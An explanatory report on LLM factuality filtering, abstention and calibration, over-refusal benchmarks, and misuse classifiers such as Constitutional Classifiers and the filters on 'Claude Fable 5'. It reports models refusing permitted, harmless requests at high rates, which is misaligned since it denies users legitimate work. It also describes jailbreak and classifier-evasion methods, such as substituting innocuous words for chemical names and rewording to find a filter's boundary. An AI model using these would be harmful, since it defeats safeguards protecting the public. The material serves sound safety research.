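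Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, instead trained a small network to predict how strict the threshold should be from the wording of the question, so their method needs no such groups. They tested it on open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as books, cities and landmarks. With one threshold for all questions and a target of 80% of answers free of false claims, Mistral 7B reached 73% on landmarks and 86% on inventions. The adaptive method brought these figures to 79% and 81%.

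| Study | Answers | Share free of false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, biographies | 80% | about 50% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, search questions | about 90% | about 75% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, mathematics | about 90% | about 90% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Mistral 7B by category, method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | 80% (target) | 8–18% |
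| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Gemma-3 12B by category, method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | 80% (target) | 7–15% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Mistral 7B by category, adaptive method | 80% (target) | 8–19% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Gemma-3 12B by category, adaptive method | 80% (target) | 11–21% |

The adaptive method made the share of error-free answers more even across categories but removed about as much text overall. It removed 82.0% of Mistral's true claims, compared with 82.2% for the single threshold, and left an average of 3.7 claims per answer out of roughly two dozen. The method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès removed somewhat more claims than either.

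So much text disappears partly because the target applies to the whole answer, and the risk of an error grows with each claim, as it does with each step of a robot's task. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%. An operator could instead require that, say, 90% of the remaining claims be true, but Mohri and Hashimoto found that this saved little text.

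The results also depend on how well the scores identify false claims. About 19% of all claims in Mistral's answers were false. Among the claims that the best scoring method tried by Rubashevskii and colleagues picked out as likely to be false, only about 36% were false on average, so the filter has to delete many true claims to catch the false ones. GPT-4's better results may come from a stronger model, better scores or easier questions, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

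### Answering above a confidence target

For a short question, the model has only to decide whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling it how sure it needs to be. The instructions give a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

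p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so it cancels out three right ones. With t = 0.9 it costs 9 points.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports a confidence of 0.95 for 40 of them, 0.80 for 20, 0.60 for 20 and 0.30 for 20. The table shows the results at t = 0.75 if these figures are accurate.

| Cut-off | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score |
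|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28 | −12 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 32 |

If the reported confidence may be up to 0.1 too high, a reported 0.80 could be a true 0.70, which is below the target, so the operator has to raise the cut-off to 0.85. The model then gives 20 fewer answers. If its confidence was accurate, 16 of those 20 would have been right, and withholding them loses 4 points (16 − 3 × 4). If its confidence was 0.1 too high, 14 would have been right, and withholding them avoids a net loss of 4 points (3 × 6 − 14).

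The same error does more damage at a higher target. With t = 0.9, the cut-off rises to 1, and the model can give none of the 40 answers it would have given without the error. At t = 0.75, an error of 0.25 has the same effect.

### Poor calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The *expected calibration error* measures how far a model is from this. Researchers compute it by grouping responses by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

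In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured calibration as part of a wider test of whether models abstain when they should. They took questions with a supporting text and used language models to introduce flaws, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise. Each flaw came in three strengths. A careful reader can work around a weak flaw and should still answer, while a medium or strong one makes a reliable answer impossible. Several models had to approve each test unanimously, and a human expert accepted about 93% of a sample from the single-document set and 88% from the multi-document set.

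The single-document set has 1,600 tests built from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly in their original form, so errors come from the flaws rather than the questions' difficulty. On this set, the leading models' expected calibration error ranged from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers and from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals. If an operator added even the smallest calibration error for answers, 0.406, to a target of 0.75, the cut-off would exceed 1 and the model could answer nothing.

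These errors probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because refusing was the correct response in about two-thirds of the tests. A model that usually answers confidently will be wrong much more often on these tests than on everyday questions.

An operator can also use *conformal abstention*, which doesn't rely on the stated confidence values being accurate. It uses labelled questions to set the cut-off so that the share of questions that receive a wrong answer stays below a limit. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, so the method works even if all the scores are too high. In the example of 100 questions, a limit of 10% would allow the model to answer the 60 questions with the highest confidence, which produce 6 errors, but not the next 20, which would add 8 more. The limit applies to the error rate across all 100 questions, which is 6% here, while the error rate among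 the 60 answered questions is 10%.

Withholding uncertain answers works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, more than 73% of responses carried the maximum confidence, although accuracy was only 40% to 69%. If a model gives 73 of 100 answers with maximum confidence and 69% of these are right, no confidence cut-off can separate the about 50 right answers from the 23 wrong ones. To meet even a fairly modest target, such as each answer being at least 75% likely to be right, the model would have to withhold all 73, including the right ones.

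### False and missed refusals

A model can abstain when it should have answered (a false refusal) or answer when it should have abstained (a missed refusal). On the single-document set, Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates, so models that missed fewer refusals usually made more false refusals. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but refused more than 60% of the weakly flawed questions it could have answered. Its false refusal rate on unaltered questions would be much lower.

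The correlation suggests that models differ largely in how cautious they are, which is like moving the limit on a meter without making the meter more accurate. But the trade-off may not be fixed. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the right reason to refuse in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal, the best result on this set, without GPT-4o's extreme caution. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised refusal accuracy in every size of one open model family, compared with training on example answers alone. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

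Longer material made the task harder. A second set of 1,506 tests gave the models several documents with each question. The best model gave the right reason for refusing in 47.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

One objection to relying on abstention is that developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the example of 100 questions, a model that always answers scores 72, while one that abstains when its confidence is below 0.75 scores 54, even though it makes 6 errors instead of 28.

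The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is slightly lower (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

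They also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from reducing errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained when they judged that their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, including in benchmarks that developers already use. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Under such rules, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini. Testing a model at several penalties also shows whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, without requiring it to report a numerical confidence.

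Stating a penalty addresses the incentive problem well, but a model must also be able to identify which of its answers are doubtful, and a penalty does not give it that ability. It is unclear how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. GPT-4o's false refusals suggest that a model developed while these benchmarks were in use can still become too cautious.

Some guessing begins in a model's initial training. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to abstain instead of guessing. Better models and web search will not remove the need to abstain, because some facts are not recorded anywhere.

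Recent error rates are still high on some tests. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one, and Claude about 0.63. At t = 0.75, a model scores zero with one wrong answer for every three right ones, a ratio of 0.33, so both would score below zero. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, only Claude would score above zero. These ratios depend heavily on how hard the questions are, and they leave out how often each model abstained. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Either model might do better if the questions included the penalty, since the penalty determines whether a model should stop answering at 50% confidence or at 75%.

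## Language models that refuse harmful requests: thresholds and false alarms

A language model may also refuse a request because it seems dangerous, even if the answer would be reliable. Harm depends partly on the user's intent, which the model can judge only from the text. A question about a toxic chemical may come from a student or a poisoner. Developers therefore make models refuse some requests that are only possibly harmful, so the models also refuse some harmless ones.

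### Refusal as a threshold on a score

Suppose a filter scores each request for how harmful it looks and blocks every request above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. To catch 95% of harmful requests, the threshold must be 1.645 below their average, at 2.355. About 0.9% of harmless requests also score above 2.355, and these are the false alarms.

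The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked at this separation of 4 and at a separation of 5.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked, separation 4 | Harmless requests blocked, separation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.8% |

Lowering the refusal threshold catches more harmful requests, but each further gain adds more false alarms than the last. A score that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones can catch as many with fewer false alarms, just as a more accurate meter allows a smaller safety margin.

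Separations of about 4 occur in practice. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. They tested it on 500 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. The separations for three small open models were between 3.18 and 4.25.

However, normal curves make the trade-off look too favourable. At a separation of 4.25, they predict that a threshold catching 97% of harmful prompts would block about 0.9% of harmless ones. The probe with that separation blocked about 7%, so its scores must have had more outliers than a normal distribution would.

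### When harmful requests are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. The same filter would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

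The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocked requests in the million to be harmful. Stricter thresholds raise that rate. At a separation of 4, raising detection from 95% to 99% stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 38,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful answer could do.

The detection rate can also overstate the protection, since a blocked user can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Developers therefore also hire people to attack their filters persistently, a practice known as red-teaming.

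### How benchmarks measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest pairs such prompts with harmful ones that resemble them. One of its harmless prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench is a larger collection of such harmless prompts.

These prompts expose mistakes efficiently, but they do not measure how often mistakes occur in ordinary use. If harmless benchmark prompts scored 2 on average instead of 0, the filter with a threshold of 2.355 would block 36% of them. But if only one in 100 ordinary requests were like these, they would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

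A single model's results vary widely between benchmarks. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) also used ToxiGen, which contains statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, whose prompts come from Wikipedia and are mostly innocuous. The table shows how often two of their models refused harmless prompts.

| Model | ToxiGen | OR-Bench | XSTest | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
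| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 11.12% | 4.22% | 2.80% |
| Airavata-7B | 50.04% | 40.70% | 1.56% | 0.62% |

The older benchmarks have become easy for newer commercial models. In August 2026, Jordan gave six such models 7,664 prompts from ten collections and found that they made few errors on the classic over-refusal tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

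Some of the refusals that these benchmarks count as errors may be reasonable. *ORFuzz* (2025) asked people to rate the prompts and found that their judgements often differed from the benchmarks' labels. One OR-Bench prompt, a request for ways to express controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, was labelled harmless but received a toxicity rating of 0.975.

A developer needs a random sample of real requests to measure the false alarm rate in ordinary use, and someone has to judge which of the refused requests were harmless.

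### The audit of 21 models

In an audit published in May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models and used two of those models to sort all the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, although their full results list 22 models and a minimum of 0.04%, for Mistral-7B. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, was only −0.032.

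| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A correlation near zero is consistent with the trade-off in the threshold model, because that trade-off applies to one language model at a time. Language models also differ in how well they separate harmful from harmless requests, and better separation lowers both error rates. Two hypothetical models, each with a lenient and a strict threshold, illustrate this.

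| Model and setting | Separation | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| A, strict | 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| B, lenient | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| B, strict | 4 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Making either model stricter means it answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Across the four rows, however, the correlation between the two error rates is only −0.15, because model A does worse than model B overall.

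Chang and colleagues observed the trade-off in Llama-3.2-3B by changing only the score threshold at which their system forces a refusal. Raising that threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 reduced over-refusal from 14% to 11% on XSTest and from 8% to 5% on OR-Bench, but also reduced correct refusals on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts, from 93% to 76%.

The audit's near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which was developed for India and is far worse than most of the others on both measures. Without it, the figures in the full results give a correlation of about −0.38, which suggests some trade-off between models as well, although with 21 models it could be due to chance. The measurements also contain random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

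Comparing individual models gives stronger evidence that much over-refusal is avoidable. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are similar in size and answered almost none of the harmful prompts, but Llama refused about 14 times as many harmless ones. Llama's extra caution did not measurably improve safety on these prompts. It might still help against attackers who adapt their wording, which a fixed set of prompts cannot test.

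*ORFuzz* found little sign that five models tended to refuse the same harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. No prompt made all five refuse, and only nine made at least three refuse. If the prompts themselves were too ambiguous to answer, the models' refusals should overlap more.

A single model's inconsistent decisions also point to avoidable errors. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 borderline prompts by paraphrasing existing ones. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9%. The researchers compared each refused prompt with the most similar prompts the same model had answered, using measures such as how much the model's predictions differed between them. By their cut-off, about half of Llama's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 2.45% of Qwen's.

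Two wordings of the same request carry the same risk, so refusing only one does not protect against a user who tries the other. Some of these paraphrases may have changed the request's meaning, though, because the automatic similarity test was fairly loose.

Better separation of harmful from harmless requests cannot remove all over-refusal. If a student and a poisoner send exactly the same words, a score based only on those words will be the same for both.

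### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented attempt to reduce false alarms while keeping strong protection. These separate models check the user's prompt and the main model's answer as it appears, and stop the answer if a score crosses a threshold. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are designed mainly to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, prompting strategies that make a model answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

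*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that prioritised robustness and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Participants in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a strategy that got it to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

An improved system for the same range of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The versions differ in training data and thresholds, and the chemical-weapons version covers fewer topics, so the fall from 44% can't be attributed to better separation of harmful and harmless requests alone.

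The 0.38-point increase is also imprecise, since it corresponds to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that it was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so the average understates the loss for people who often ask about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by first limiting false alarms. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. Within these limits and one other, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. This keeps the system usable but doesn't cap the share of attacks that get through.

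In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version focused on chemical weapons. No one obtained answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood a longer test, but that test used different questions and rules.

### The next generation of classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to improve the score itself. The earlier output classifier checked the answer without the prompt, so an attacker could have the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of dangerous chemicals. An *exchange classifier* evaluates the prompt and answer together, which makes such substitutions easier to recognise, but it needed 50% more compute than the previous system.

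To reduce computing, Cunningham and colleagues used two stages. In the final system, a linear probe checks all traffic using activations that the main model has already computed, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on, so a false alarm in the first stage usually uses some extra computing but does not affect the user.

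Averaging also improves separation when the two scores make different mistakes. If each score has a separation of 4 and their errors are independent, the average has a separation of 4√2, or about 5.7. At 99% detection, this reduces false alarms from 4.7% to about 0.04%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the separation is about 4.6 and false alarms fall only to 1.1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of another external classifier. They also found that combining the probe with the larger classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone.

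| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows a much clearer saving in computing than reduction in refusals. It reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing and cuts refusals by 87%, based on a fall in the refusal rate from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the previous generation had a rate of 0.073%, and against that the reduction is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

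The evidence for greater robustness is promising but limited. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could partly be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. The figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the classifiers scored in the background. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful. If 100 of a million requests were harmful and the system caught 95, about 405 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms. These are research results, and the filters on a released model may cover other subjects and use stricter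 thresholds.

### Training on reasons

Filters don't change the main model's own refusals, so other methods try to correct those. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trace many false refusals to stock phrases in the training data, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". They argue that models learn to associate these phrases with alarming words in a request instead of with its meaning.

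Researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version of the training data, each safety response began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. Another version removed the refusal and kept the reasons.

| Model and training responses | Harmless XSTest prompts not properly answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
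|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and reasons | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | 29% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal and reasons | 51% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, reasons only | 25% | 4% | 6% |

False refusals roughly halved, while harmful compliance rose by up to 6 percentage points. Greater leniency may explain part of the drop in false refusals. In the threshold model, letting Llama answer 6% of harmful requests instead of 2% would by itself reduce false refusals from 61% to about 41%. The further fall to 29% and the unchanged result on AdvBench both suggest that the training also improved the separation of harmful from harmless requests.

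Training on reasons that named the specific danger in a request worked better than training on generic warnings. It reduced false refusals on XSTest to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but Mistral then answered 8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. On jailbreak tests, models trained only on reasons were about as robust as those trained on both refusals and reasons. Larger models that already have extensive safety training may respond differently.

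### Checking the response before changing it

RISA, the system that Chang and colleagues built around their probe, leaves the model unchanged and checks its first response. If the model has answered a prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmful, RISA substitutes a stock refusal. If the model has refused a prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmless, RISA prompts the model again with added guidance. If the score falls in between, RISA keeps the first response.

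This raised correct refusals on every harmful test set for all three models, for example from 50% to 94% for Llama-3.2-3B on Do-Not-Answer. Over-refusal changed less consistently.

| Model | OR-Bench over-refusal, before | After | XSTest over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26% | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 46% | 7% | 13% |

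Imposing a refusal always works, but a model told to retry after refusing may refuse again. RISA had Qwen3-4B retry 84 of the 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts, but over-refusal fell by only 9 percentage points, or about 18 prompts.

RISA sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, with a target error rate of 5% for each kind of mistake. On XSTest, it still made Llama-3.2-3B refuse 12 of the 98 harmless prompts that the model had answered without it. A guarantee that holds on average can fail for one kind of prompt, as in Mariya's study of medical questions.

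### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training method limits what an answer may contain and rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within those limits, instead of teaching it which requests to answer and which to refuse. A model asked about a dangerous reaction can explain the principle and leave out the quantities. OpenAI reported that answers to requests with both harmless and harmful uses became safer, failures became less severe, and the model became more helpful.

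Jordan's results suggest that such partial answers are often possible. Of 265 refused requests for usable content, 263 were no longer refused when rewritten as requests for explanations of the same topic. But a chemist who legitimately needs the quantities still doesn't get them, and a benchmark that counts only refusals would record this as a success.

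## The misuse filters on Claude Fable: a deployed margin and its narrowing

A developer can be unsure about a whole model as well as about a single request. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the most serious risks, sets capability thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not shown that it falls below the threshold by a large enough margin to allow for error in the tests.

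### Claude Opus 4 and the inconclusive test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than the ASL-2 used for all its earlier models. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. It had not determined whether Opus 4 did, but could not rule it out.

Suppose a test rates a dangerous capability from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and the rating may be off by 10. A model rated 49 is certainly below the threshold. A model rated 51 is probably below it too, but could be at 61, so it gets the stricter safeguards. Measurement error reduces a reactor's power by 2%, but here a two-point difference in ratings changes the safeguards for everyone who uses the model. If the rating could be off by only 5, neither model would get the stricter safeguards.

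The effect on users depends on what the stricter class forbids. For Opus 4 it forbade little that was useful, because the new classifiers targeted only extended help with these weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards if later tests placed the model below the threshold.

### The launch of Fable 5

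The same kind of caution later affected much more ordinary work. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that screened for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a copy. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

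The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, the new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialised protein models, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

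The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the research classifiers in the previous section refused. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a filter, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of triggering one at least once.

An average over sessions also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology, and the filter triggers on all of those and on 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4.5%, even though the biologists can't use Fable at all.

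### Fallback instead of refusal

Users lose less when a blocked request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that an Anthropic product head put Fable 5's performance 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8's. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 100 harmless tasks, of which Fable would have completed 80 and Opus would complete 65. Refusing them loses 80 completed tasks, while falling back to Opus loses 15. With fallback, the operator could therefore use a much wider margin, blocking about five times as many harmless requests for the same loss.

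The design protects against misuse only if the weaker fallback model can't do the dangerous task well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. An attacker who triggers the filter therefore gains nothing over what Opus 4.8 already offers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

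False alarms also do less harm when the fallback model is better, even if the classifier stays the same. By August, biology requests were falling back to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

Some of the loss shows up in benchmark scores. As paddo points out, Anthropic's results for version 5.1 show Fable scoring 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two models have identical weights. The cybersecurity filter had interrupted tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that such scores are hard for outsiders to determine because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

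### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the harmless requests that the cybersecurity filter blocks on purpose a "safety margin". Its diagram orders requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful and marks a boundary beyond which the filter blocks everything. Anthropic puts this boundary well before the requests it wants to stop, so the filter also blocks requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

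The strip allows for the classifier's errors, just as the distance e allows for a meter's. It also protects against minor jailbreaks. An attacker may use unusual wording to get one kind of request slightly past the boundary, but if the request still falls within the strip, the answer is very unlikely to be dangerous.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish.

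| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocked as margin |

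Harmless requests therefore get blocked for different reasons. If the filter stops someone debugging a program, a more accurate classifier could let the request through. Penetration testers, who attack a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses, are also harmless, but the rules block their work because a criminal could send the same request. They need either a different rule or a way to prove who they are, such as Anthropic's access programmes for vetted users.

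### Restrictions that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with limits on requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users who made these requests saw no notice and got no fallback. The system card, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that Anthropic would make the model less effective by, for example, modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

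Researchers found the passage in the 319-page document within hours. According to Goldman, they mainly complained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the risk of helping foreign adversaries improve their AI.

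Anthropic had hidden the filter partly to keep it narrow. In a post reproduced in frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it. Someone who sees a block can reword the request until the notice disappears, and so learn where the boundary is. A visible filter therefore has to block a wider range of requests to remain effective, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

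Secrecy thus made false alarms rarer but each one more harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can try another model, but one who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it. Users also had no way to notice and report these errors, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked that they were rare.

### Wider in July, narrower from August

The cybersecurity margin grew before it shrank. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

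Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By its account, the researchers had entered the margin but not gone beyond it. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If a government treats any entry into the margin as a breach, the margin stops working as a buffer, and the developer has to add another one outside it.

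The margin then narrowed three times. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the first change. The second came with Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*), and the third with Fable 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

| Month in 2026 | Area | Reported fall | What Anthropic counted | Where |
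|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Biology | about 85% | Fallbacks | Its products, in testing |
| September | Cybersecurity | about 60% | Interventions per session | "Some users" |
| November | Both | about 55% | Blocks | Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, in early testing |

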